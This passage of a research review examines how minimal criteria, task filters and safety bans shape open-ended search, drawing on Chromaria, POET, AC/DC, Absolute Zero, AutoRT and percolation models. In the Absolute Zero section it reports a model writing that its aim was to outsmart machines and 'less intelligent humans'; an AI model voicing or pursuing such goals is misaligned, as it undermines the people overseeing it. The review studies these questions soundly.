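The strict runs stagnated because mutants with new colours rarely found ground that matched them. The first creature was magenta and blue, and its descendants planted themselves among those colours and added more of them to the ground. A mutant that found no match disappeared without leaving its colour for others to match. Under the moderate criterion, a slightly different creature could plant, and the next one could then differ a little more.

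With no criterion, the world failed for the opposite reason. Mutations often damage the neural network that lets a creature find a place and plant itself. Normally a creature with such damage has no offspring, but here it reproduced as readily as any other, so the damage accumulated. Creatures began crashing into walls. Eventually none of them requested to plant, although the program would have granted any request. Only creatures that made the request left their bodies in the world, so the world stopped changing. In the runs with a criterion, the rate of successful planting roughly doubled over time.

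The bin count would have missed this collapse, because runs with no criterion filled all 216 bins, just as the forgiving runs did. Creatures in the forgiving runs behaved in more varied ways than under any other setting, while those in runs with no criterion were losing the only skill the world had required of them. Anyone who measures how much a safety limit hinders a search by counting different artifacts could make the same mistake and treat the loss of worthless artifacts as a loss of discoveries.

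Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution requires a minimal criterion, and all ten runs without one did stagnate. But those runs had no other selection either, since every creature had offspring and novelty wasn't rewarded. Novelty search in the enclosed maze worked without an explicit criterion because it selected for novelty and the walls kept that novelty relevant. The Chromaria experiment shows that the system needs some pressure to preserve competence, but not that this pressure must be a pass-or-fail rule.

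Soros and colleagues also observed that a criterion's strictness differs from the share of candidates it rejects, which bears directly on safety limits. Many creatures can pass a very strict criterion, as long as they all resemble those that passed before. A high pass rate is therefore poor evidence that a filter does little to limit what the search produces, because the population may have adapted to the filter and stopped producing anything it would reject. Measuring the filter's effect requires running the search with a looser filter and comparing the results, as they did.

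Part of the drop from 178.5 bins to 51 follows from the way Soros and colleagues measured it, because the criterion restricts colour and the bins count colour. They note that designers may be able to compensate for an overly strict criterion by running the search for longer. They tested only three levels of strictness in one simulated world, which isn't enough to say where the best setting would lie elsewhere. They describe the desirable setting as a balance between order and chaos, but whether the moderate or the forgiving criterion did better in Chromaria depends on whether one values orderly change or variety of behaviour.

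### New ways to meet the same standard

A criterion can be loose enough and still bring evolution to a halt if there are only a few ways to satisfy it. Soros and Stanley made this one of four conditions that they think any open-ended evolution must meet:

1. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they reproduce, and meeting it must take some real interaction with the world.
2. New individuals must create new opportunities for meeting the criterion.
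3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals may cap their size or complexity.

The first individual must already meet the criterion, or nothing could reproduce. On Earth, the first cell could copy itself. In Chromaria, Soros and Stanley used novelty search to find a first creature that could plant.

Soros and Stanley illustrate new opportunities with the giraffe, which couldn't have evolved before there were trees. Nobody designed trees to give giraffes that opportunity, and Soros and Stanley argue that no designer could plan an endless series of such opportunities, so evolution has to produce them itself.

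They tested this condition by making creatures unable to sense one another. The criterion was as strict as before, but planted creatures no longer added to the colours that others could match, so creatures could plant only on the original border and background. They ran each version of the world for 50,000 reproductions, five times with each of two different first creatures. The population spread and diversified in every normal run and in none of the restricted ones. They also recorded where creatures went during their lives and calculated the variance of these positions. In the worlds with a magenta and blue border, the variance averaged 1,579 in normal runs and 625 in restricted ones. In those with a cyan and blue border, it averaged 1,273 and 380.

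The comparison suggests that how designers word a safety standard may matter as much as how strict it is. A rule that admits only designs from an approved list resembles the restricted version of Chromaria, because nothing the search invents can add to the list. A rule that specifies a result, such as never sending data over a network, lets the search find new kinds of program that comply. Both rules might reject the same share of candidates at first, but only the second lets new artifacts create further ways to pass.

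If the other conditions are correct, they would also rule out some safety limits. A permanent cap on program size would violate the condition that complexity be unbounded, and a script that fixes every interaction in advance would violate the condition that individuals choose their own interactions. Soros and Stanley offer all four conditions as hypotheses and leave open whether they are sufficient together. Soros's dissertation, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018), continued the tests in Chromaria, so the evidence still comes from a single world built to satisfy the conditions.

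In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that try to get through them. As *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes the rules, a network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. A new maze gives the networks another way to qualify, and a new network does the same for the mazes.

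The system has no archive, novelty score or measure of behaviour, yet a single run produced increasingly complex mazes with a broad range of layouts, along with networks that took many different routes through them. The restriction on reproduction directs the search, as a novelty score does in other systems, so removing it would leave the search without direction. Later systems apply similar tests on a larger scale, including POET and the system that Dai, Meinardus and colleagues used to breed language models together with their tasks in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026).

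The maze rule discards any maze that no current network can solve, even if a network bred a thousand generations later could have solved it easily. Brant and Stanley's system can tolerate this loss because mazes are easy to make and a similar one may turn up again. The loss would matter more in a search whose artifacts are rare or hard to make.

### Useless candidates and dangerous ones

The minimal criteria that helped these searches mostly removed candidates that could do very little. They rejected robots that had left the maze, networks that could solve no maze, and creatures that had lost the ability to plant. Dai and colleagues similarly use a "gibberish filter", in which a language model reads sample answers from each newly bred model and the system discards models whose answers are incoherent. Few of these rejected candidates were likely to have had valuable descendants.

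A criterion that prevents robots that have left the maze from reproducing helps because every search has a limited number of trials. If a search has 1,000 trials and would otherwise use 900 of them on the offspring of those robots, the criterion leaves all 1,000 for exploring inside the maze, instead of 100.

A safety rule excludes candidates because of the harm they could do, and doing harm often takes skill. A program that finds unknown flaws in other people's software would pass any reasonable test of competence. It might also be the ancestor of a program that repairs such flaws. Suppose 1,000 equally capable programs would each receive one trial, and a rule excludes 100 of them. Reallocating those 100 trials gives the remaining 900 programs only about 11% more, but the search loses any discovery it could have reached only through the excluded programs.

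The strict runs in Chromaria are closer to this situation than the maze is. Under the strict criterion, a creature could travel well, find a suitable place and try to plant, yet leave no offspring because its colours were slightly too different. The moderate criterion would have let many such creatures reproduce, and their descendants would have changed the ground for other creatures. But colour in Chromaria isn't dangerous, so the experiment measures only the loss from excluding capable candidates, with no benefit to weigh against it.

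Some safety rules mainly exclude useless candidates. A self-modifying program that deletes its own files or uses up all its computer's memory is harmful and unproductive, and a search would probably do better without its descendants. The success of minimal criteria in the maze is reasonable evidence that such a rule would help. A rule that excludes capable candidates may hinder the search, depending on whether the remaining candidates can lead to the same discoveries.

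## Filters on which new tasks enter training

Some open-ended systems generate the tasks their agents train on. When a system makes new tasks by randomly changing old ones, many are too easy for the agents to learn anything from, and many others are impossible. Designers therefore add a solvability filter, which admits a new task only if it is neither impossible nor trivial for the current agents. They could add a safety test at the same point to keep dangerous tasks out of training. The loss from such a test would depend on what the agents would have learned from the rejected tasks, and experiments with existing filters provide some evidence about this.

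### Tasks slightly beyond current ability

The system in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, which can include gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls the walker. POET starts with one flat course and an untrained agent. It then repeatedly makes new courses by altering existing ones, trains each agent on its own course, and tests agents on each other's courses.

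In POET, a course can produce variants once its agent scores at least 200, which usually means that the walker can reach the end. POET makes 512 variants, for example by widening the gaps, and tests each with an agent inherited from the parent course. Only variants on which the agent scores between 50 and 300 can enter training. When too many variants pass, POET ranks them. In the general description of the algorithm, the courses least like earlier ones enter first, but in the account of the experiment, those with the lowest scores do. POET trains on at most 20 courses at a time and drops the oldest to make room.

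POET's filter is looser than Brant and Stanley's rule for mazes, which rejects any maze that no current network can solve. POET counts a course as solved at 230 points, but it admits a course on which a walker scores only 50, because that walker has made some progress and may learn to solve the course with more training.

To test whether the invented courses helped agents learn, POET's designers trained new agents directly on each of five difficult courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same learning algorithm and made five attempts per course. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on large steps and 19.2 on a mixture of obstacles. Agents lost 100 points for falling, so these agents learned to walk up to an obstacle and stand still.

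All five scores are below 50, so POET's filter would have rejected these courses if its agents had scored no higher. POET could admit them because its agents had already learned on other courses. A solvability filter's rejection can therefore be temporary, as long as the system can later produce the same task or a similar one.

The designers also tried a planned curriculum, which started on flat ground and added obstacles step by step until it reached a chosen course. With as much training as POET used, agents trained this way often solved the easiest of three groups of POET's courses but failed on the two harder groups. POET did better partly because it moved agents between courses. In each of three runs, it checked about 19,000 times whether an agent from another course should replace a course's own agent, and about half the time one did.

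In one case, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it, training on a course with small stumps, learned to stand up so that it could jump over them. When POET moved the copy back to flat ground, it eventually scored 349, while the crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Training on a harder task can thus lead to a better solution of an easier one, and few designers would have guessed that stumps would improve walking on flat ground. When agents could not transfer between courses at all, POET solved none of the hardest courses.

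None of these experiments removed the score limits, so they show the value of many connected tasks without showing how much the filter contributed.

Google DeepMind's XLand, a simulated world of three-dimensional games from 2021, filtered proposed tasks by comparing how the agent in training and a control policy did on each one. A task entered training if the control did badly, the agent usually did better than the control, and the agent still seldom scored high. If the control did well, the task was probably trivial, and if the agent did no better than the control, the task was probably too hard.

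### Measuring how much an agent could learn

Fixed score limits suit one kind of task, so researchers have looked for a more general measure. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), which introduced a method called PAIRED, uses regret. This is the difference between the best score any agent could achieve on a level and the score of the current agent:

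$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\theta)-U(\pi,\theta)$$

Here π is the current agent, θ is the level, and *U* is the expected score. Regret is zero on a level the agent has mastered, and also on an impossible level, because even the best agent would score nothing there.

The best possible score is usually unknown, so training systems have to estimate it. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked two common estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task. One did not correlate with how much the robot could learn from a level, and the other correlated only weakly. Systems that relied on these estimates spent much of their training on levels the robot had already mastered. In a version with several robots, they did no better than a system that picked levels at random.

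Rutherford and colleagues instead use a measure called learnability, which applies to tasks that an agent either solves or fails. If the agent solves a level with probability *p*, the level's learnability is *p*(1 − *p*). The first factor is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent solves the level half the time, and is only 0.09 when it solves the level one time in ten or nine times in ten.

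The two measures differ most on levels the agent never solves. The values in the regret column below hold if success scores 1, failure scores 0, and the best possible agent always succeeds.

| Chance of success, *p* | Learnability | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If designers knew the true regret, they could distinguish a level that is too hard for now from an impossible one. Learnability is zero for both, so a filter based on it rejects every task the agent currently cannot solve.

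Rutherford and colleagues' learnability-based training method reduces this effect. It regularly tests the agent on thousands of random levels and keeps the most learnable. By default, half of the levels in each round of training come from this selection and half are random, so the agent still trains on levels that the filter would have rejected. The method outperformed the regret-based ones in all four of their test settings. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score to choose its levels.

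Training with either measure can also stall. Beukman, Coward and colleagues found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) that a system choosing levels by regret can end up offering only levels where regret can't fall further. The agent then stops learning, although it could still improve on other levels. With their alternative algorithm, the agent kept learning. According to *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), the stall can occur when a level involves chance or hides information from the agent.

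Suppose a prize lies behind one of two identical doors. The best policy for that level opens the right door, but an agent that can't see the prize has to guess, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it practises. Scoring levels by learnability has the same problem, because a success rate of one half gets the maximum score of 0.25. A filter meant only to help learning can therefore hold it back, even without a safety rule.

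### Judging whether a task is interesting or valid

A task can be learnable but pointless. For example, an agent that has learned to collect three stones could make measurable progress by learning to collect four, then five. OMNI, a 2023 method, asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting and trains on those that are also learnable. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC (2024), has a language model write new tasks as code, then discards those that a model judges to add nothing interesting to the archive.

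A filter that uses a language model to judge new tasks tends to reflect present taste, because language models learn from what people have already written. It could reject a task that seems dull now but would have been a stepping stone. Lehman and Stanley saw the same danger in judging candidates by their progress towards a goal.

AC/DC, a system in which Dai and colleagues at Sakana AI evolved language models together with tasks, uses related filters. A large language model writes new tasks. A judge model then compares each one with the three most similar earlier tasks and rejects it if it isn't novel enough. The system also removes any task that none of its current models can solve and restores its parent task.

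Dai and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and measured coverage, the percentage of benchmark questions that at least one model in a selected group answers correctly:

| Version | Three models | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 60.82 | 69.00 |
| Without the gibberish filter | 58.43 | 68.12 |
| Without the task novelty filter | 60.32 | 68.63 |
| Models selected for performance alone | 58.36 | 67.82 |

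Removing the gibberish filter, which discards incoherent models, lowered performance by 2.39 points with three models and 0.88 with eight. (The paper's text gives 2.46 and 1.18, but its table lists those as the losses from selecting models for performance alone.) Removing the novelty filter for tasks lowered performance by only 0.50 and 0.37 points. Nobody removed the filter for impossible tasks separately, so its effect is unknown.

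These results show that the two filters did no overall harm to performance on benchmarks, which contain only questions people already know how to ask. The results therefore can't show whether the novelty filter rejected a task that would have led to something unexpected. Even with the filters, three expert reviewers rated 69% of a sample of AC/DC's tasks as unlike those in standard benchmarks, compared with 10% of a sample of actual benchmark tasks.

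Filters can also exclude tasks simply because their answers are hard to check. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on programming tasks that it wrote itself, without any written by people. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of them from the others. Before a program can enter training, it has to pass three checks:

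1. It must run without an error and return something.
2. It must not use certain software packages that could damage the system running it.
3. It must give the same output when run twice.

The last check removes programs that involve chance, because a fixed answer is much easier to verify. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the excluded programs may cover a larger class of behaviours, and they hope to include them in future versions.

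The model also earns a reward for writing tasks of suitable difficulty. The reward is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model solves the task, but tasks it always or never solves earn nothing. This gives the model an incentive but doesn't filter tasks, because every valid task enters the store.

"Absolute Zero" reports experiments that compare adjusting the difficulty of tasks with removing a whole category of them. The complete system averaged 46.8 on tests of coding and mathematics. Ending the model's training in writing better tasks lowered the average by 1.4 points. Removing the tasks that ask for a missing program lowered it by 3.0, and keeping only those that ask for an output lowered it by 3.5. Removing one kind of task therefore lowered the average about twice as much as removing the incentive to choose a suitable difficulty. The experiments used a single model with seven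 billion parameters, and the excluded tasks weren't dangerous. But the results are a reason to expect a safety rule to reduce performance more when it bans a whole category than when it removes scattered examples.

The ban on certain packages is a narrow safety rule. One banned package copies and deletes files, so the model gets no practice at programs that use it. The ban's effect on the model's abilities is unknown because Zhao and colleagues didn't test a version without it. They also found a danger that the ban doesn't address. While training a version based on Meta's Llama 3.1, they saw it write that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A harmless program passes all three checks regardless of what the model wrote while reasoning about it. Zhao and colleagues call the episode an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still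 need oversight.

### Adding a safety test to the filter

Google DeepMind has tried a much broader safety test on real robots. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ran more than 20 robots at once in offices and kitchens and collected about 77,000 trials over seven months. One model describes the images from a robot's camera, and a language model then generates tasks for the robot's single arm. In a second query, a language model either rejects each task or assigns it to a method of control, such as a person operating the robot remotely.

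Task proposal and filtering both follow a written "robot constitution". Its safety rules discourage tasks that involve people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. The filter also tests for ability, since other rules cover what the robot can't physically do, such as lifting heavy things or using two arms.

To measure the filter's accuracy, Ahn and colleagues labelled 259 proposed tasks by hand, judging 228 safe and feasible and 31 unsuitable. The filter rejected 17 of the unsuitable tasks, but also 28 (12%) of the acceptable ones. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed were all meant for human operators, who refused to carry them out. The system had asked for more variety in those tasks, and Ahn and colleagues blame the errors on this demand.

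They also tested the filter in five scenes containing sharp objects, people or lifelike toy animals. They generated tasks with three different prompts, one of which deliberately asked for unsafe tasks, and filtered them both with and without the constitution. Adding up the results for all three prompts gives these totals:

| Filter | Unsuitable tasks rejected, of 92 | Acceptable tasks rejected, of 57 |
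|---|---|---|
| Without the constitution | 18 | 15 |
| With the constitution | 79 | 11 |

Adding the rules made the filter far better at catching unsuitable tasks, and it rejected slightly fewer acceptable ones. Some of the improvement may come from the rules about the robot's physical limits. The numbers are small, but they are evidence against the idea that a stricter safety filter must reject harmless tasks more often. A vague filter can wrongly accept many tasks and wrongly reject many others, and clearer rules can reduce both kinds of mistake.

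The filtered tasks were also varied. Ahn and colleagues measured the average distance in meaning between instructions, which can be at most 1.41. It was between 1.10 and 1.14 for AutoRT's filtered instructions, depending on the model that described the scenes, and 1.07 for the hand-designed tasks of an earlier robot project. The researchers didn't report the figure for unfiltered instructions, so the filter may still have reduced variety.

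A robot trained under these rules gets little or no practice at cutting food, handing someone a cup or plugging in a lamp, all of which a household robot might need to do. Rejecting an acceptable task by mistake matters less than these exclusions, because the system will probably propose something similar in another kitchen.

A solvability filter admits harder courses as agents improve, but a ban on sharp objects stays the same until somebody changes it. Ahn and colleagues based their safety rules on what their robots could currently do, so at least some of the bans should be open to revision. Designers could, for example, allow blunt knives once a robot handles spoons reliably. They would have no reason to relax a rule against tasks that are dangerous at any level of skill, such as making a weapon.

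We can't tell from AutoRT whether such bans block later discoveries, because it proposes tasks from what a robot sees and doesn't build them from earlier ones. Rejecting one task therefore doesn't remove later tasks that would have been built from it. In a system like POET, a ban could also prevent later discoveries. Suppose POET's designers had banned stumps because a walker might trip over them. The agent on flat ground would have missed the training that taught it to stand up. In an experiment, the designers left that agent to train alone for another 3,000 rounds, and it kept crouching.

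## Forbidden regions and the intermediate steps they remove

A ban can keep a search from reaching a permitted artifact if every route to that artifact passes through banned ones. Suppose a search designs machines by adding or removing one part at a time. Each machine must have a battery or an engine, but not both, and an engine needs an exhaust pipe. Only three designs satisfy these rules: a battery alone, a battery with a pipe, and an engine with a pipe. A search that starts with the battery alone can add or remove the pipe, but it can never reach the design with an engine, because it would have to pass through a machine with both power sources or neither.

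Researchers call a candidate feasible if it satisfies all the constraints and infeasible otherwise. How much a search loses depends on how it handles infeasible candidates and how well the feasible ones connect to each other.

### What a search can do with infeasible candidates

The simplest option is to discard infeasible candidates, as minimal criteria novelty search does. This does little harm when they are rare, but when nearly all candidates are infeasible, the search stalls until it finds a feasible one by chance. Discarding also throws away useful parts, since a machine that breaks the rules by having both power sources may contain an excellent engine.

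A search can instead subtract a penalty from an infeasible candidate's fitness. Too high a penalty has the same effect as discarding the candidate, while too low a penalty lets the search waste time on infeasible candidates. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015), in *Constrained Novelty Search*, point out that penalties are poorly suited to novelty search. Novelty depends on distances between candidates, so it is unclear whether to lower the infeasible candidate's score or the distances between it and its feasible neighbours.

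Repair changes an infeasible candidate until it satisfies the rules, for example by removing the battery from the machine with two power sources. Designers have to know how to make the repair, and working that out can be as hard as solving the original problem.

The fourth option is to keep infeasible candidates in a separate population. Members breed only within their own population, but each child joins whichever population it qualifies for. The machine with two power sources can therefore survive and have a feasible child that keeps only the engine. Such algorithms usually favour infeasible candidates that are close to feasible, which makes sense because the best designs often lie near the limit of what is feasible, such as a cheap machine part that is only just strong enough.

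### Unplayable game levels as stepping stones

Liapis and colleagues compared discarding unplayable maps with keeping them in a separate population, using maps for strategy games. Each map is a square grid of passable and impassable tiles, with some bases and resources. A map is playable if passable paths connect every base to every other base and every resource. The program repaired maps that had the wrong number of bases or resources, but it had no straightforward way to repair blocked paths, so playability was the constraint they tested.

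The constraint was harder to satisfy on larger maps. Of a million random maps of each size, about 30,000 were playable at 8 by 8 tiles, 852 at 12 by 12, and 10 at 16 by 16.

Plain novelty search ignored playability, and minimal criteria novelty search discarded unplayable maps. Two new methods kept unplayable maps in a separate population, and both selected playable maps for novelty. One selected the unplayable maps closest to playable, measured by the share of connections that were blocked. For example, a map with two bases and four resources has eight base-to-resource connections. If one resource can't be reached from either base, two of the eight are blocked, and the map's score is 0.25. The other method selected unplayable maps for being unlike other unplayable maps.

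Each run lasted 100 generations with a population of 100 maps, and each method had 50 runs per setting. In some settings, new maps combined parts of two parents, with a 1% chance of mutation. In others, each new map was a mutated copy of one parent. This table shows the average percentage of tiles on which two playable maps differed at the end:

| Method | Medium, two parents | Medium, mutation | Large, two parents | Large, mutation |
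|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore playability | 19 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Discard unplayable maps | 30 | 57 | 18 | 54 |
| Keep them, select the nearly playable | 42 | 58 | 36 | 54 |
| Keep them, select the novel | 48 | 57 | 29 | 52 |

The zeros mean that plain novelty search ended with almost no playable large maps. It sometimes found one but lost it a generation later, because nothing marked the map as valuable.

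When each map had two parents, discarding unplayable maps produced many playable maps that looked alike. On medium maps, this method ended with about 95 playable maps out of 100, while the two new methods ended with about 50 each. On large maps, discarding found a playable map in only 7 of 50 runs, while selecting nearly playable maps succeeded in all 50 and selecting novel maps succeeded in 30.

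When the search used only mutation, these differences almost disappeared. Every method found a playable large map in every run, although discarding unplayable maps took about 20 generations on average to find one, and selecting nearly playable maps took about 6.

A likely explanation is that a search that mostly combines parents can't easily replace the parts it discards, whereas mutation keeps making new ones. Another experiment by Liapis and colleagues supports this. They put one playable map into each starting population, so the method that discards infeasible maps no longer had to find its first playable map. When the search combined two parents, that method's large maps still differed on only 27% of tiles, compared with 36% and 43% for the new methods. With mutation, they differed on 49%, compared with 47% for both new methods. Keeping infeasible candidates therefore seems to help most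 when the search has no other way to produce the parts they contain.

The best method depended on the conditions. Selecting nearly playable maps was the most reliable when playable maps were very rare and the search started with none. Selecting novel maps often gave more variety once the search had a playable map, probably because it could find separate groups of playable maps. Discarding unplayable maps did well in populations of only 20, where splitting the population left too few playable maps for the search. Each new method produced significantly more variety than discarding in 28 of 42 comparisons.

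Both new methods also relied on a rule that at least half of all offspring must have playable parents. Without it, the method that selected novel unplayable maps ended with about one playable large map. The measure of variety is also limited because it counts tiles that differ. Mutation changes tiles directly, and two maps with different tiles can still play alike.

Infeasible candidates also differ in how useful they are as parents. Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022), in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, evolved spaceships for a computer game, where a ship was infeasible if its blocks overlapped or it lacked a required part. The standard method selected the infeasible ships that broke the fewest rules. Their version trained a neural network to predict how likely a ship was to have feasible children and how good those children would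 be. Over 20 runs, the best ship scored an average of 2.97 with their version and 2.89 with the standard method, a gain of only about 3%. They didn't compare either version with discarding infeasible ships, so the result doesn't show how much a search gains by keeping them.

A search can also miss permitted artifacts when no ban blocks the path to them. Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2013) note in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* that every search explores some areas too much and others hardly at all, because of how it represents artifacts and measures difference. A restricted search's failure to find an artifact is therefore weak evidence against the restriction unless the same search finds the artifact without it.

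### How much can be banned before routes disappear

Percolation theory, the mathematics of when random gaps break up a network, can help estimate how a ban affects routes. In one model, every possible artifact is a cell in an enormous square grid, and a search moves between cells that share a side. If designers ban a few cells at random, the search can go around them. *Results for a critical threshold, the correction-to-scaling exponent and susceptibility amplitude ratio* (Ziff, 2011) reports that long routes exist only if more than 59.27% of cells remain open. Once designers ban about 41%, a search from any starting point can reach only a limited patch.

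The limit depends on which steps the search can take. Malarz and Galam calculated in *Square lattice site percolation at increasing ranges of neighbor interactions* that if diagonal moves also count, long routes need only about 40.7% of cells to be open. Designers could then ban up to about 59% of cells.

Most artifacts can vary in far more than two ways. Gavrilets and Gravner (1997), in *Percolation on the Fitness Hypercube and the Evolution of Reproductive Isolation*, studied this case for living things, treating each combination of genes as either able to survive or not. The same mathematics applies to designs with *n* traits, each present or absent. Every design has *n* neighbours that differ from it in one trait. If a random fraction *p* of designs is allowed, a design has about *np* allowed neighbours, each of which leads to about *np* more. The number of designs within reach keeps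 growing if *np* is greater than 1 and soon stops growing if it is less. A large connected region therefore exists when

$$p>\frac{1}{n}$$

With 1,000 traits, the region survives as long as slightly more than 0.1% of designs are allowed. An equation in Gravner, Pitman and Gavrilets, in *Percolation on Fitness Landscapes*, makes it possible to estimate the share *s* of allowed designs that belong to the region:

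$$s=1-e^{-nps}$$

For 1,000 traits, it gives these results:

| Designs allowed | Allowed neighbours per design | Allowed designs in the large region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | Almost none |
| 0.11% | 1.1 | 18% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 99% |

A random ban on 99.8% of designs would thus leave 80% of the remaining designs connected in one large region. That region comes close to every point in the space, so a design outside it usually has something similar inside. But about 14% of the allowed designs would have no allowed neighbour, so they would be out of reach. Gravner and colleagues note that all the allowed designs connect to each other only if more than half of all designs are allowed.

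These results apply to random bans. A deliberate ban can form a wall that cuts the space in two while removing very little of it. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, banning one full column removes 0.1% of the cells and separates the left side from the right.

Suppose designers ban every design that has exactly 400 of the 1,000 possible traits. A search that adds or removes one trait at a time can't get from 399 to 401 without passing through 400. The ban removes only about one design in 22 billion, but nearly all designs have more than 400 traits, so a search that starts with simple designs, those with fewer than 400, loses access to almost the whole space.

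A ban can also remove many designs without cutting off any of the others. If the designers forbid a single trait, such as a network connection, they remove half of all designs. The search can still turn any allowed design into any other by changing the remaining 999 traits one at a time.

Safety rules often forbid combinations, like the rule against having both a battery and an engine. Gravner and colleagues analysed random bans on pairs, which might forbid one trait together with another, or one trait without another. Each ban removes only a quarter of all designs. With 1,000 traits there are about two million possible bans, but in a large space, a random set with noticeably more bans than traits almost certainly leaves no allowed design. Designers don't choose rules at random, and they can check that at least their starting design is allowed, but many mild rules together can still be far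 more restrictive than any one of them.

Safety bans also tend to cover groups of similar designs. Gravner and colleagues modelled this by linking some neighbouring designs at random, so that linked designs were allowed or banned together. With an average of half a link per design, the large region needed half as many allowed designs as without links. With two links per design, it needed almost three times as many, because much of the space then belonged to one huge group that was probably banned as a whole. They reached these results by an informal argument and checked it with simulations of 10 to 20 traits.

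The percentage of designs that a ban removes is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms the search. A small ban can do great damage if it completely walls off the best designs from the starting point. But a wall blocks a search only if it is at least as thick as the search's largest step, and a search that can change two traits at once can jump from 399 to 401, skipping 400. Designers can also start a second search on the other side if they already know of an allowed design there. Even where a route exists, a search may take too long to find it, and these calculations don't estimate how long that would take.

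### Novelty search inside a boundary

A boundary could also harm a search by leaving it with nothing new to find. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues tested whether novelty search remains productive after it reaches the edges of a limited space in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020). They measured evolvability, meaning how much of the space a candidate's mutated offspring reach and how evenly they spread over it. Their tests included a robot in a maze and a robotic arm that pushed a ball around a closed arena.

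Novelty search kept evolvability high throughout 1,000 generations, long after it had reached the edges, and did better than rewarding progress towards a goal or choosing parents at random. When many recent candidates end up in one area, that area becomes less novel, so the search favours older areas again. This constant movement favours candidates whose offspring can travel far. When Doncieux and colleagues restarted the population and stopped updating the record used to measure novelty, evolvability stayed low.

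They also tried rewarding candidates for going beyond the area already explored. The candidates moved to the edges and stayed there. Evolvability fell because candidates whose offspring barely moved were the most likely to keep their place. How a search responds to a boundary therefore depends partly on what it rewards.

The boundaries in these experiments were physical limits, such as the arena's walls, so the search lost nothing by staying inside them. The results show that a search can stay productive in a closed space, but they don't show that the best artifacts would be among those a ban allows. Doncieux and colleagues also expect the effect to fail where most offspring don't work, as with two-legged walking or mazes with narrow corridors. Bans that left only narrow routes between allowed artifacts might cause the same problem.

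### Finding good artifacts without testing bad ones

The two-population methods create and test infeasible candidates. The benchmark that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed forbids this for catastrophic artifacts. It is based on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts artifacts into many categories, called niches, and keeps the best artifact found in each. The search would receive lists of wanted and unwanted niches, and would have to reach high scores in the wanted niches without ever discovering a high-scoring artifact in an unwanted one.

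The search would control which niches it bred from, so it could avoid breeding from a niche whose artifacts often had offspring in an unwanted one. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it might use the meanings of the niches to predict which ones are risky. They also ask how much the search would lose by avoiding unwanted niches at a given level of confidence. The loss would probably be greatest when the only route to a wanted niche ran through an unwanted one.

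They proposed a simpler version in which novelty search would have to discover as many ways of controlling a robot as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. An experiment in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022) comes close to this. A robot learned varied movements on flat ground, where only a circular area was safe. With two standard methods, which chose movements at random, the robot wandered far outside the circle. The new method chose movements that kept the robot inside and used a recovery procedure when it left. Over 10 runs, the robot rarely took even one step outside, and it never went more than 50 centimetres beyond the edge, the distance at which the researchers would have had to move it back.

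This restriction is easier to satisfy than a ban on kinds of artifact. Walking left is dangerous near the left edge of the circle but safe in the middle, so the robot can wait and try the movement elsewhere. If a movement were dangerous everywhere, the robot could never try it, and the search would lose anything that could develop only from that movement.

### When infeasible artifacts are safe to keep

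An unplayable game map harms nobody. The program can detect a blocked path by examining the grid, without anyone playing the map, and can breed from the map without releasing it. A search can keep an artifact as a stepping stone if the artifact can do harm only when people use it and it stays inside the system.

Testing in the real world can itself cause harm. In standard MAP-Elites, as *Guided Safe Shooting* (2022) describes it, every new controller runs on the real system before the algorithm stores it. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) notes that most mutations produce defective behaviour, which may cause damage. It suggests training a model to block unsafe actions, or representing controllers so that mutations are less destructive. It also warns that safe exploration may be impossible without some human oversight.

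The test can be made harmless by running it in simulation, where a fall breaks nothing. Liapis and colleagues suggest keeping robot controllers that fall over in a separate population and favouring those that stay upright longest. The search could then use controllers that fall as intermediate steps towards ones that walk. But a controller that is safe in simulation may still fail on a real robot.

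A simulation doesn't help when the danger lies in the information itself. If a search designs a deadly pathogen, simulating its effects doesn't make the design safer and may confirm that it works. Keeping such designs in a separate population would be worse, because selecting them for novelty would build up a varied collection, and selecting those closest to the limit would favour ones that look almost acceptable. Such a search has to reject dangerous designs before it evaluates or stores them, even if some would have led to harmless and valuable discoveries.

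## Limits built into how variants arise: evidence from biological evolution

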